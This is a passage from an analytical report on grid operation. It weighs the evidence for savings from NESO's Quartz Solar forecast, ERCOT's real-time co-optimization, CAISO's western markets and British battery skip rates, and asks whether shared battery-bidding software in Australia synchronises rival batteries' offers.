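Those two reductions came with a little more risk. The six-hour model had recommended too little reserve in 0.6% of half-hours, already twice the target, and this rose to 0.8%, or about 35 more half-hours a year. Such a shortfall wouldn't normally cause a blackout, since NESO has other measures, but the increase means part of the saving came from being less cautious.

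Some of the saving may also be noise. Kalair also gave the models Sheffield Solar's later estimates of actual solar output, which were in effect a perfect forecast, but the reductions were only 64 MW and 24 MW. Removing all solar data from the day-ahead model reduced its reserve by 81 MW, almost as much as adding the new forecast, with slightly less risk. Kalair warns that adding or removing data can change the fitted model considerably, and that wind and the time of day matter much more to reserve than solar does.

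Without the probabilities, the new forecast was of little use for setting reserve. The six-hour model cut reserve by 286 MW, but the share of half-hours with too little reserve more than doubled, to 1.3%. To decide how much reserve to hold, an operator needs to know how wrong the forecast could be, which can't be judged from a lower average error.

The reductions in these tests are much smaller than the 680 MW in the example above. The example used errors from forecasts up to two hours ahead, while these models set reserve at least six hours ahead, when satellite images help less. The tests also cover nights, when there is no solar power to forecast.

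### The £30 million saving

The 2025 announcement estimated that Quartz Solar would help avoid at least £30 million in costs and about 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes savings of about £30 million a year since the control room began using the tool. It adds that the savings could reach £150 million by 2035 as Britain builds more solar farms.

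According to the close-down report, NESO expects to save "up to" £30 million a year by holding up to 96 MW less reserve in each half-hour. The 96 MW is close to the best results in Kalair's test, so it seems to come from a backtest, which runs a model on past data to see what it would have recommended. If the full reduction applied all year, a £30 million saving would be about £36 per megawatt of reserve per hour.

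NESO estimated the saving in a reasonable way but did not measure it. The £30 million figure is based on the best case among six models and leaves out the extra risk. The close-down report gives it as the maximum expected saving from lower reserve, whereas the announcement gave it as the minimum that Britain would save.

The calculation also depends on Dynamic Reserve Setting, whose deployment NESO still listed as a future milestone in June 2026. Unless NESO was already using an earlier version, it can't have been saving the full amount in 2025. Engineers may still have held less reserve because they trusted the forecast, but nobody has published figures for that.

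NESO also estimates that the improvement in its demand forecast is worth more than £40 million a year. It says Quartz Solar reduced the forecast's error by 8%, or "many tens of MW". To convert megawatts into pounds, it used a rule of thumb from National Grid's *Electricity System Operator Forward Plan* (2018), which suggested that lowering the daily demand error by 10 MW could save £20 million a year. National Grid did not show where the rule came from. Under that rule, a 50 MW reduction could save £100 million a year, so NESO does not seem to have applied it strictly.

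The project's original success criteria included a measured change in balancing costs and emissions. NESO could still measure this by recording, every half-hour, how much reserve it would have bought with the old forecast and with the new one, and pricing the difference. A good time to do so would be the period of up to a year in which it planned to run Dynamic Reserve Setting beside its existing tool before relying on it.

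Quartz Solar was probably still worth the money. The project's three extensions cost £538,500 in total, so a tenth of the estimated saving of £30 million a year would cover them several times over. The evidence for a better forecast is strong, but the £30 million is a rough guess at what the improvement is worth.

### Batteries and flexible demand in Texas

ERCOT's forecasts of battery charge and of demand from large flexible users, chiefly cryptocurrency miners, are simpler than Quartz Solar's. ERCOT averages the predictions that seven machine-learning models make from recent data. Every hour, it updates its forecasts for the next two hours (in five-minute steps), the next day and the next week. For some extreme weather, it adds a forecast from a long short-term memory network, a kind of neural network designed for sequential data.

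Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. If one is 300 MW too high and another 300 MW too low, the errors cancel. But six of ERCOT's seven models are built from decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests on the data. ERCOT also retrains all seven every morning on the same data, from the previous ten days.

Training only on recent data helps in Texas, where new batteries connect so often that data soon go out of date, but it is a handicap when the weather changes suddenly. A decision tree cannot predict a value outside the range of its training data, and ten mild days contain no example of how miners behave in a heat wave. The neural network may make up for this, but ERCOT gives no error figures for the network.

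ERCOT has published results for what it calls a typical week. The battery forecast was off by 619 MWh on average, about 6% of the energy in the batteries, and was more accurate between 4 and 7 pm. The forecast of flexible demand was off by 185 MW, or 6.6%, over the whole week, but by 449 MW, or 16%, between 4 and 7 pm. Large errors are particularly unwelcome in those hours because that is when solar output starts to fall in summer.

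A single week is very little evidence. ERCOT also did not compare the results with those of a simpler method, such as assuming that each hour will look like the same hour of the day before, so it is impossible to tell how much machine learning contributed.

These errors are small beside ERCOT's 4,000 MW goal for its day-ahead forecast of net load. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates the risk of large errors two days ahead. For the peak hours of 10 September 2026, it rated the risk as low for demand (an error under 1,500 MW) and medium for wind and solar (between 1,500 and 3,000 MW each). But it rated the risk for net load as high, meaning that net load could exceed the forecast by more than 4,000 MW. For example, if demand is 1,000 MW above forecast while wind and solar are each 2,000 MW below, other plants have to supply an extra 5,000 MW.

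One weather system can affect demand, wind and solar at the same time. The solar error is then not independent of the others, so the errors don't cancel out as the square-root formula in the reserve example above assumes.

Uncertainty can also be expensive when the feared outcome doesn't occur. In January 2026, day-ahead prices in Texas were higher on average than real-time prices, which ERCOT (2026) attributes to uncertainty about a winter storm. Better forecasts could reduce that cost even if they didn't change dispatch.

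### What the average hides

Two forecasts can have the same average error but very different consequences. A forecast that is always 200 MW out is easy to manage. One that is almost perfect on 19 days and 4,000 MW out on the twentieth also has an average error of about 200 MW, but an operator would need far more reserve to use it safely.

Quartz Solar makes large errors less often than the old forecast did, but probably more often than a bell curve would suggest. If its errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 292 MW, an error of more than 1 GW would occur about once in 1,600 forecasts. NESO recorded such errors on one day in twenty. The comparison is loose because each day includes many forecasts, some of which may be made more than two hours ahead. Even so, an operator that set its reserve from the average error and a bell curve could easily hold too little reserve.

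Solar forecasts are known to handle sudden changes poorly. *SolarBench* (2026), a collection of more than six million sky and satellite images from 11 sites around the world, lets researchers test different models on the same data. Its tests found a gap between the models' average accuracy and their ability to capture rapid swings in sunlight, which are the difficult part for balancing.

A more accurate forecast also tends to make its largest errors on the same days as the old one. Enverus, a company that sells forecasts, compared its predictions of Texan wind power with ERCOT's over four days in October 2025. ERCOT's average day-ahead error ranged from 1,401 MW to 3,739 MW. Enverus was more accurate every day, but both were least accurate on 29 October, when Enverus's error was 2,485 MW. Four days chosen by the seller are not a fair test of which forecast is better, but they do show how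 much the error can change within a week.

Forecasts are harder to test for weather missing from the training data, because a normal test year contains little of it. The team trained the first Quartz models on data from 2020 alone, and preparing older data took much longer than expected. Snow on solar panels can cut their output under a clear sky, and a model trained on hardly any snow may predict a sunny day's output.

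One way to reduce large errors is to run the solar model on many versions of the weather forecast, each with slightly different starting conditions. If the versions disagree, the operator knows that the forecast for that day is uncertain. When Open Climate Fix tried this with 50 versions, average accuracy improved by 5% and large errors fell by up to 12%. NESO has not yet added the method to the live service.

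The software can fail as well. Quartz Solar has been available more than 99.5% of the time, but that could still mean up to 44 hours a year without it, and small parts of its code broke in a leap year. Engineers therefore need a backup forecast. Eight energy traders and smart-home companies also use Quartz Solar, so a wrong forecast could mislead them and NESO at the same time. The trials did not test deliberate tampering with the satellite images or panel readings.

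Demand also changes unexpectedly, and NESO attributes some of these changes to live sport and popular television. A solar forecast can help predict demand around midday, which used to be the hardest part of the day to forecast. National Grid based its 2018/19 targets on past performance, and in every month it permitted the largest error for the daytime minimum, up to 1,110 MW in April. Quartz Solar cannot improve demand forecasts after dark. The closest to a test of machine learning on abrupt changes in demand is ERCOT's forecast of demand from flexible users, which performed badly in the early evening.

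## How automated dispatch works and what its records show

After forecasting net load, a grid operator must decide which plants will supply it. In Texas and California, software makes most of that decision every five minutes. In Britain, engineers still make much of it themselves, with more help from software each year. The operators and their market monitors publish enough figures to compare the promised savings with the results.

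### Finding the cheapest dispatch

Economic dispatch starts with a list of offers. Each plant *i* asks a price cᵢ per megawatt-hour, and the software chooses its output pᵢ. In the simplest version, it minimises the total cost, Σcᵢpᵢ, subject to these conditions:

- Total output equals demand: Σpᵢ = D.
- Each plant stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- The flow on each power line stays within the line's limit.

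Limits on how much power the lines can carry can force the software to leave cheap power unused. Without those limits, it could use the cheapest plant first, then the next cheapest, until there was enough power.

Suppose wind farms in the north offer 100 MW at £0/MWh and a gas plant in the south offers power at £80/MWh. All the demand, 100 MW, is in the south, and the line from north to south can carry 60 MW. The cheapest solution is to use 60 MW of wind and 40 MW of gas and curtail the other 40 MW of wind, which costs 40 × £80 = £3,200 an hour. Each extra megawatt of line capacity would save £80 an hour, until the line could carry all the wind.

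Texas and California turn these costs into local prices. Another megawatt of demand in the north would use spare wind, so the price there would be £0. In the south it would need more gas, so the price would be £80. A company planning a battery or a factory could see from the prices where power was plentiful.

Britain has a single wholesale price, so the wind farms can sell all 100 MW to southern customers even though the line can't carry it all. NESO then pays the gas plant to produce 40 MW and arranges for the wind farms to produce 40 MW less. Wind farm owners often ask for compensation, because they lose a subsidy on power they don't produce. If they asked for £50/MWh, NESO's bill would rise by £2,000 an hour, although every plant would be doing the same as in the first example. A better optimiser would not remove that extra cost, because it comes from the market rules.

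### Why software cannot route wind power

Dispatch software changes how much power enters the grid at each place. It does not direct each generator's power along a particular line, because electricity takes all available paths at once, in proportions that depend on the lines' electrical properties. Operators can influence the flows by switching lines or using special transformers, but ordinary dispatch treats the network's layout as fixed.

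In a simple example, three towns, A, B and C, have identical lines between each pair. A power station at A supplies 90 MW to customers at C. The path through B is twice as long as the direct one, so it carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 60 MW, and the other 30 MW goes through B.

Now suppose the direct line can carry only 50 MW. The path through B has room for another 10 MW, but the software can't choose which path the power takes. It has to reduce A's output to 60 MW and have a plant at B produce 30 MW. Two thirds of A's power (40 MW) and one third of B's (10 MW) then flow along the direct line from A to C, for a total of 50 MW. Moving 30 MW of generation to B takes only 10 MW off the direct line, so relieving it this way is costly if the plant at B is expensive.

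Real dispatch software does this calculation with a table of sensitivities, which give each plant's effect on each line. It also has to allow for faults. NESO's *Skip rates* explains that the British control room plans for the sudden loss of a double circuit, usually two lines on the same pylons. The remaining lines need spare capacity to take over the flow, so the limit in normal operation can be well below what the lines could carry.

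### A battery behind the bottleneck

A battery beside the northern wind farms would reduce curtailment but wouldn't save gas straight away. If it can charge at 40 MW and hold 80 MWh, it can absorb all the surplus wind for two hours. The south still needs 40 MW of gas during those hours, so the cost stays at £3,200 an hour.

The saving comes when the wind drops and the battery can discharge. At 20 MW of wind, the line has room for another 40 MW. If 15% of the energy is lost in storage, the battery can deliver 68 MWh and replace gas that would have cost £5,440. But if the wind keeps blowing at full strength, the battery is full after two hours and curtailment starts again. The battery can't discharge then because the line is also full. A charged battery in the south could replace gas at once, but it couldn't absorb the surplus from the north.

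A battery's owner, often using bidding software, has to choose a price that reflects what the energy will be worth later, unless the dispatch program optimises several time periods together, as the Grand Optimiser would.

Britain's single wholesale price lets a battery behind a full transmission line sell its energy for the next half-hour, and NESO then has to pay it not to deliver. The battery still has the energy, so it can sell it again for the following half-hour. NESO calls this repetitive re-trading and describes it as rational for the owner but unhelpful to the grid. Each of NESO's actions may be the cheapest available at the time, yet the series can cost more than turning down another generator at the start.

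NESO's consultation on this problem closed on 26 November 2026. The options it is considering include turning down generators before batteries and limiting how many times a battery can cycle while the line is full. Under either option, engineers might pass over the cheapest offer in one half-hour to save money over the whole event.

### Five-minute dispatch and bulk instructions

In Texas and California, nobody approves the five-minute targets one by one. In Britain, plant owners tell NESO what they plan to produce, and NESO changes those plans where necessary by accepting offers to produce more or bids to produce less.

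Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* reports that NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or more than four a minute. ERCOT issues 30 million instructions a year, about twelve times that rate, but it sends a plant a target even when the plant's output hardly needs to change, so the counts don't measure how hard either grid is to run.

Small units take more work to dispatch when a control room issues instructions by hand. A large gas plant can supply 400 MW after one instruction, whereas getting the same amount from 20 MW batteries takes 20. An engineer in a hurry has good reason to choose the gas plant even if the batteries are a little cheaper.

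NESO built the Open Balancing Platform to address this. Its software works out the best set of instructions and can send hundreds of them on one command from the control room. NESO launched it in December 2023 and had to deal with a fault that month. At first the platform handled only batteries and small units, but NESO expects it to replace the older dispatch systems by 2027.

Battery use grew quickly after the launch. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, battery instructions rose by 1,347% and the energy dispatched from batteries by 425%. The average instruction therefore carried little more than a third as much energy as before, so counting instructions exaggerates the improvement. Some of the growth came from new batteries. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* puts the British battery fleet at 7.5 GW by the end of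 2025.

The platform has had to work within older arrangements. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* explains that the control room groups units into zones, such as North, South, Wind and Battery, to manage the workload and suit the dispatch algorithm. Each unit belongs to only one zone, and the zones do not match the bottlenecks in the network. Choosing the cheapest batteries in one zone and the cheapest gas plants in another does not guarantee the cheapest combination of the two.

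NESO planned to start running a National Dispatch Optimiser alongside its older optimisers in January 2026, according to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*. From April, engineers would set the limit for a bottleneck and the software would choose the cheapest dispatch within that limit. This would bring the division of work between engineers and software closer to that in Texas.

Better data on batteries may help as much as better optimisation. Under an older rule, a battery could declare only as much power as it could sustain for 30 minutes. A 50 MW battery with 10 MWh left had to declare 20 MW, even if NESO needed 50 MW for only ten minutes. GC0166, a change to the technical rules, lets owners state how much energy their batteries can deliver or absorb. Owners had until 5 November 2026 to comply.

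### What skip rates measure

A skip occurs when NESO accepts a more expensive offer over a cheaper one, for example by taking gas at £110/MWh when a battery was available at £90. The skip rate measures skips by the amount of energy involved. NESO publishes one version as a share of all balancing actions and another as a share of only those taken to match supply with demand, which excludes actions for other purposes such as relieving a congested line.

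The second version is the one usually quoted. Before calculating it, NESO removes energy that its engineers could not have used, such as power from behind a transmission line at capacity or from plants that need more than half an hour's notice. Some of the remaining skips are sensible. For example, an engineer who saves a cheap battery for the evening peak creates a skip, because the method looks at each five-minute period separately.

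Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, reports how the overall rate changed during 2025, and NESO's answers to industry questions give battery rates for the same months. ESS News compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) compares the summers (June to August).

| Measure | Earlier period | Later period |
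|---|---|---|
| Skip rate, all technologies | 43% (January 2025) | 32% (December 2025) |
| Skip rate, batteries | 47% (January 2025) | 42% (December 2025) |
| Skip rate, batteries | 49% (January–June 2025) | 38% (January–June 2026) |
| Skip rate, pumped storage | 59% (January–June 2025) | 49% (January–June 2026) |
| Energy offered by batteries | Summer 2025 | More than twice as much in summer 2026 |
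| Battery energy that NESO accepted | Summer 2025 | Almost the same in summer 2026 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which months are compared. The rate for batteries improved by 5 percentage points between January and December 2025, but by 11 points between the first and second halves of the year. January's rate was below the first-half average, so the rate must have risen before it fell.

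Modo's figures are compatible with the improvement because they measure the share of batteries' offers that NESO accepts. That share halves if batteries offer twice as much and NESO accepts the same amount. The skip rate counts only usable offers that were cheaper than what NESO chose instead.

Suppose batteries offer 100 MWh one summer, of which 40 MWh is both usable and cheaper than the alternatives. NESO accepts 20 MWh of that 40, which is 20% of all the energy offered and gives a skip rate of 50%. The next summer batteries offer 200 MWh, but much of it is too expensive or behind power lines that are already full, so only 32 MWh qualifies. If NESO again accepts 20 MWh, the share of offered energy it accepts falls to 10%, but the skip rate also falls, to 37.5%.

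This could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Gas prices were about 50% higher in summer 2026, which should have made gas plants more expensive and batteries more competitive, although batteries also had to pay more to charge. Modo describes the skip rate as getting worse. Only June is in both comparisons, so the rate could have fallen in the first half of the year and risen in July and August. NESO publishes a list for each five-minute period of the units that were cheap enough to use, which would allow a proper comparison for those months.

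The accepted volume matters more to battery owners than the skip rate. They earned money at a rate of £64,000 per megawatt per year in both summers, even though power prices were higher in 2026. For consumers, the cost of the skips matters more. NESO puts it at £2.9 million a month, or about £35 million a year, which is a little over £1 per household if households paid all of it. If the cost fell in proportion to the skip rate, the improvement during 2025 would save roughly £10 million a year.

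Even the £35 million may overstate the avoidable cost, because it depends partly on how often batteries could charge and discharge. When NESO assumed that batteries would complete no more than one full cycle a day, the estimate fell by about 25%. On the other hand, the £35 million leaves out skips in the actions that relieve full lines, which NESO only later began working out how to measure.

NESO credits the fall in the skip rate from 43% to 32% only partly to the platform. It also mentions a tool that shows engineers their skips almost as they happen and another that suggests which units to instruct next, and it has added and trained control room staff. These changes overlapped, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from optimisation.

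Dyke (2026), in *Skip Rate Reduction Target*, set a target of 30% on average for the first half of 2026. His later article on progress mentions June 2026 but gives no skip rate after December 2025, so it doesn't show whether NESO met the target. NESO also plans to revise its method to account for the new battery data. It will need to calculate the rate both ways for a while, so that the new definition isn't mistaken for a change in performance.

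### Energy or reserve in Texas

ERCOT made dispatch in Texas more automatic in December 2025, again without machine learning, through a reform called Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries. Before then, ERCOT assigned reserve to plants in the day-ahead market, and its real-time software had to dispatch energy around those assignments. The software now sets energy and reserve together every five minutes.

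A plant can't use the same megawatt for both energy and reserve, so the two together can't exceed its capacity. Suppose plant A can supply 100 MW at $40/MWh and plant B can supply 120 MW at $90/MWh. The day before, forecast demand was low, so the market assigned A 50 MW of reserve. Actual demand is 150 MW.

- Under the old rules, A produces 50 MW and B produces 100 MW. The cost is $11,000 an hour.
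- With joint pricing, A produces 100 MW. B produces 50 MW and holds the 50 MW of reserve. The cost is $8,500 an hour.

Production costs fall by $2,500 an hour, and the grid keeps the same amount of reserve. Customers might not benefit, though. Plant B would supply the next megawatt in both cases, so the price would stay at $90 and A's owner would keep the saving. Published estimates for Texas differ in whether they measure savings in production costs or in customers' bills.

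The reform also reduces manual actions. Operators used to release reserves and move reserve duties between plants manually, according to ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025), and the software now does much of this. The software also treats a battery as one device, whereas the old system modelled it as a generator and a separate consumer.

### Projected and measured savings

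The largest estimates of the reform's benefits come from simulations. For *IMM Simulation of Real Time Co optimization for 2017* (2018), Potomac Economics, ERCOT's independent market monitor, used plants' actual offers and assumed that owners would not change their behaviour. ERCOT's *Real Time Co Optimization Overview* (2025) lists the estimated reductions for 2017 as $1.6 billion in energy costs, $155 million in reserve costs and $257 million in congestion costs. ERCOT's *Questions regarding IMM Software to Estimate Benefits of RTC* (2020) reports that the monitor later accepted that the $1.6 billion was probably too high. A good lower estimate would have required assumptions about how owners would behave.

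Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* shows that battery owners asked much higher prices for reserve on the day of the launch, presumably because they were worried about missing a sudden jump in energy prices.

A newer ERCOT study estimated savings of between $2.5 billion and $6.4 billion a year. Vermillion (2025), in *ERCOT*, gives the upper figure as nearly $6.5 billion, or 19% of system costs, for June 2023 to May 2024, which included a summer of extreme prices. When power is scarce, freeing a few hundred megawatts can prevent a very expensive hour, but such hours are rarer in a year with plenty of spare capacity.

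ERCOT has not published a measured dollar saving to compare with these projections. Collins (2026) reports in *Commercial Markets Update* that fewer power lines reached their limits in December and January than in November. In February 2026, ERCOT did not have to order any plants to switch on outside the market, for the first time in more than two years. But February was mild, and such orders had resumed by July. A few winter months of data are not enough to separate the effect of the reform from that of the weather.

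*6 Months in Review* (Sheldon, 2026), an analysis by the data company Yes Energy, compares prices from December to June with those in the same months a year earlier, excluding the January 2026 winter storm. The average real-time price fell from $30.20 to $26.69/MWh, and the day-ahead price fell by 15.5%. Sheldon takes this as evidence that joint pricing is working. But solar's share of generation also rose by about five percentage points, and the comparison does not adjust for that or for gas prices.

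If the reform had caused the whole fall in the real-time price, it would be worth about $1.7 billion a year at 2025 levels of consumption. That is less than the lowest figure projected in ERCOT's newer study. The projection could still be right, because prices might have risen without the reform, but these data don't confirm it.

The new system has also created a new cost. It values each reserve product with a demand curve, which sets how much the software will pay for another megawatt. Jeff McDonald, who directs the monitoring team, found in *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report* (2026) that the market was buying more slow-starting reserve than ERCOT had planned for, yet paying a shortage price for it. The software was finding the cheapest solution, but the curve it used was badly specified. McDonald recommended ending the curve at the planned amount.

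Some of the trouble has been computational. *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program* (Drake, 2026) reports that ERCOT changed the solver model after the launch and made the solver stop closer to the best possible answer. The day-ahead calculation can still take too long, and ERCOT issued nine notices of late results for this reason in June 2026. The day-ahead market also calculated some line limits from an outdated network model for the first week of February, and ERCOT could not work out the correct prices afterwards.

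### New solar farms and batteries

The Texas joint pricing reform was in effect for less than four weeks of 2025, so it can't explain that year's low prices. This helps to separate the reform's effect from that of new plant.

McDonald (2026) reports in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* that gas cost 61% more in 2025 than in 2024, but the full price of electricity, including reserves and other charges, rose by only 13.8%. Shortage payments under the old reserve pricing system averaged $0.02/MWh, the lowest since that system began, and came to about $10 million for the year. Spare capacity in Texas that could respond immediately averaged over 11,000 MW, compared with about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022. McDonald attributes most of this increase to new solar farms and batteries.

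ERCOT disagrees with the monitor on several points but accepts that solar and storage had an important effect on prices, and that joint pricing at first reduced emergency orders to switch plants on (Collins, 2026, *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*).

The trend continued in 2026. Wamsted and Feaster (2026), in *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*, found that the day-ahead price went above $125/MWh on only five days between June and September, compared with 75 in 2023. Meanwhile, solar capacity grew from 22,153 to 41,185 MW and battery capacity from 5,090 to 21,564 MW.

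Joint pricing was also running in summer 2026, so it may explain part of the improvement. But price spikes had already become 40% less frequent between the summers of 2024 and 2025, before joint pricing began. To estimate the reform's contribution, ERCOT could simulate summer 2026 under the old rules with the same plants, weather and demand. This would not measure the contribution exactly, because owners would have made different offers under those rules.

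Holding more reserve can also cancel out part of the gain from better dispatch. After the deadly blackouts of February 2021, ERCOT became more cautious. It used to order plants to run outside the market for between 202 and 613 plant-hours a year, but since 2021 the total has been in the thousands every year. It also buys more reserve. McDonald considers this excessive and warns that it holds prices down, which could discourage companies from building the plants Texas will need later.

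ERCOT answers that the monitor's measure of reserve is outdated because batteries can run down and wind and solar output can drop. McDonald replies that if these risks were serious, they would have caused shortages, which have become rare. This record is good evidence about ordinary days but weaker evidence about a rare winter storm, which ERCOT fears most. A dispatch program can find the cheapest way to hold 8,000 MW of reserve, but people have to decide whether that is the right amount.

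### Wider markets in the American West

California's largest reported savings come from letting more companies trade through the same dispatch software. They do this in the Western Energy Imbalance Market, CAISO's real-time market for the western states, which began in 2014. If California has surplus solar power at noon while a Nevada utility is burning gas, the software can reduce the gas generation and increase California's exports, provided the transmission lines have room.

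CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026) puts the market's benefits at $1.62 billion in 2025. CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Quarterly Benefits Report debuts* reports that the total since 2014 had reached $9.08 billion by the middle of 2026. CAISO calculates these benefits by comparing the cost of the actual dispatch with an estimate of what each area would have spent without the trades. The method is reasonable, but nobody can observe what the costs would have been without the trades, and CAISO runs the market it is assessing.

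Little of the benefit goes to the area run by California's grid operator, CAISO. CAISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market continues to deliver* lists $10.69 million for that area in the first quarter of 2026, about 3% of the quarter's total, compared with $103.81 million for NV Energy, the main utility in Nevada. Counting the whole $1.62 billion as a saving for Californian customers would therefore greatly overstate their benefit.

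The Extended Day-Ahead Market applies the same idea to the day before delivery, when there is still time to decide which slow-starting plants to switch on. It began on 1 May 2026 with CAISO's area and the two areas of PacifiCorp, a utility that serves six western states. It buys energy and also reserves to cover forecast errors, as CAISO's *Western Energy Markets Observations* (2026) describes.

CAISO estimates the new market's benefits for May and June at $11.38 million. PacifiCorp (2026) puts its share at $5.42 million before costs, which would leave about $6 million for CAISO's area. The real-time market's total benefits rose by about $460 million in the quarter that included those months, but that market has many more members.

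Two months in spring are too few to judge the market. CAISO also made other changes to its day-ahead market on the same day, which makes it harder to tell what caused any improvement. CAISO's *Monthly Extended Day-Ahead Market (EDAM) May Performance Report* (2026) puts California's wholesale costs at about $19/MWh in May, but costs had already been lower in 2026 than in 2025. It also lists problems that required price corrections. Portland General Electric was due to join in October 2026 and four more utilities in 2027, according to Energy Central (2026). The benefits should grow as the market covers more plants and lines, even if the optimisation stays the same.

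### The small part played by machine learning

Machine learning has a supporting role in these results, and none of the operators has measured its share of the savings. In Britain, NESO hired the consultancy Baringa to investigate why skips happen. The team uses ordinary statistics and gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, to test possible explanations, such as whether units that must run for a minimum time get skipped more often. These models don't dispatch any plants, but the work could lead to better dispatch rules.

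In Texas, forecasts of battery charge could have a more direct effect on costs. Every hour, ERCOT checks whether to switch on extra plants, using battery owners' plans for how much charge they will have. If those plans understate the charge, ERCOT may start a gas plant that isn't needed, and if they overstate it, ERCOT may start too few plants.

ERCOT and its monitor agree that the owners' figures affected these orders in 2025, and McDonald describes the forecast error as a growing problem. ERCOT's own machine-learning battery forecast might be more accurate. ERCOT could test this by rerunning past calculations with that forecast instead of the owners' plans, then counting the unnecessary starts it would have avoided and the necessary ones it would have missed.

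## Shared and synchronised battery software

Many battery owners rely on bidding software to plan their batteries' charge, and rival owners may buy it from the same company. A grid could then have hundreds of separately owned batteries but only a few programs controlling when they sell power.

The most detailed evidence of how shared battery software affects a market comes from Australia. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) identifies the software used by most of the large batteries in the country's main electricity market and compares the batteries' offers over eleven months.

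### From a price forecast to an offer

The lowest price a battery should accept depends on what its energy will be worth later. Eschenbaum calculates this price by dividing the value of a stored megawatt-hour by the share of energy not lost in discharging, then adding the cost of wear.

Suppose the software forecasts that stored energy will be worth 100 Australian dollars (A$100) per megawatt-hour (MWh) later in the evening. If the battery loses 8% of its stored energy in discharging, delivering 1 MWh uses about 1.09 MWh, worth A$109. Wear adds A$10, so the battery should discharge now only if the price is above A$119 per MWh.

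The value of stored energy depends on how full the battery is. A nearly empty battery can save its last energy for the most expensive few minutes of the evening, while a full one has to sell over several hours, some of them cheaper, so its minimum selling price should be lower. The value also depends on the forecast, because a higher expected price at 8 pm raises the battery's minimum selling price at 6 pm. *Balance of Power*, a study of storage in the same market, estimates that relying on the market operator's own price forecasts could cut a battery's trading revenue by between 6% and about 50%.

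In Australia, an owner chooses up to ten selling prices for each battery by 12:30 pm the day before. The prices are then fixed, but the owner can change how many megawatts to offer at each price until shortly before each five-minute dispatch. To save energy for later, the software moves megawatts to a price above its forecast of the market price.

Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), a letter from the battery company to the Australian energy regulator, describes how the company's Mosaic software works. Mosaic reads the battery's condition, forecasts prices with machine learning and then runs an optimisation constrained by the market rules, the battery's physical limits and the owner's preferences. If conditions change, Mosaic can send revised figures every five minutes for all remaining dispatch periods.

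It is unclear how much people intervene. Fluence says its customers have a trader on shift at all hours who can restrict the prices the software uses or enter an offer by hand. But it also says that running a battery efficiently and within the rules is nearly impossible without some automation. Eschenbaum thinks the calculation is so complex that owners rarely override their software. Neither gives a count of overrides. People probably set the strategy, and the software writes most of the offers.

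Owners may also lack the information to challenge the software. Energy-Storage.news reports that optimisers, which trade on behalf of battery owners, often keep their algorithms and price forecasts secret. Software companies also provide some of the human supervision. In *Battery energy storage operators and optimizers* (Berini, 2025), a directory of American providers, Tesla advertises supervision by its own engineers for its bidding software, Autobidder. Rival batteries can therefore share human supervisors as well as software.

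### Two products in Australia

Eschenbaum identified the software from investor documents, owners' public statements and known combinations of hardware and software. This linked 42 of 52 large batteries to 11 providers. Of their 6,640 MW, Tesla's Autobidder ran 2,320 MW and Fluence's Mosaic 2,190 MW, together about two-thirds. The method can't detect whether an owner changed provider during the study.

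Regional shares matter more than the national figure, because each region has its own price. Fluence had 63% of the known capacity in New South Wales, while Tesla had 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria. The largest provider in South Australia had only 29%.

Eschenbaum then measured how closely pairs of batteries moved together, using a correlation scale on which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. On 1 July 2025, partway through the study, the market operator began publishing the total battery charge in each region and the previous day's charge for each battery.

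| Pair of batteries | Timing of changes to offers, before and after July 2025 | Level of offers, before and after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.216 → 0.354 | 0.369 → 0.371 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.196 → 0.252 | 0.221 → 0.178 |
| Different software, same region | 0.044 → 0.035 | 0.271 → 0.226 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.050 → 0.035 | 0.217 → 0.180 |

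When batteries change their offers depends mainly on their software. Batteries using the same product changed their offers together even when they were hundreds of kilometres apart, while neighbouring batteries using different products hardly did. The level of the offers also depends on local conditions, but within a region, batteries that shared software still made more similar offers.

Publishing the charge data seems to have made the market more efficient. Eschenbaum looked for changes to energy offers that would have earned a battery at least one dollar more, and found them in 21.7% of the sampled cases before July and 8.8% afterwards. But the data also gave each provider a clearer common signal, and its batteries became more synchronised relative to the others. *AI and energy*, a staff paper from the Australian rule-maker AEMC, recommends publishing only the information needed for efficient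 bidding, to make collusion harder. Eschenbaum's results suggest that publishing less could make the market less efficient.

Similar behaviour by batteries is not evidence of collusion, because two batteries with the same forecast should often make similar offers even if each is run only to make money for its owner. In Eschenbaum's simplified model of bidding without collusion, having fewer providers leaves the average price unchanged but makes prices rise further when power is scarce and fall further when it is plentiful. Customers can still pay more overall, because they tend to use more electricity when it is scarce and prices are higher.

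### Do batteries hold back to help rivals?

Eschenbaum tested whether batteries gave up profit in a way that helped rivals on the same software, which would be a worse problem than similar forecasts.

Take the battery above, which should sell at any price over A$119. The market price is A$150. The battery is selling 30 MW and has another 20 MW on offer at a slightly higher price, so nobody buys it. Suppose that selling the extra 20 MW would lower the market price to A$148:

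- The battery would earn 20 × (148 − 119) = A$580 an hour on the extra power and lose 30 × 2 = A$60 on the power it already sells. Its owner would gain A$520.
- Other owners' batteries on the same software are selling 300 MW. They would lose 300 × 2 = A$600.

An owner who cares only about their own profit should sell the extra power. Holding it back makes sense only if the software weights rivals' profit at 520/600 (about 0.87) or more, where 0 means that rivals' profit doesn't count and 1 means that it counts as much as the owner's.

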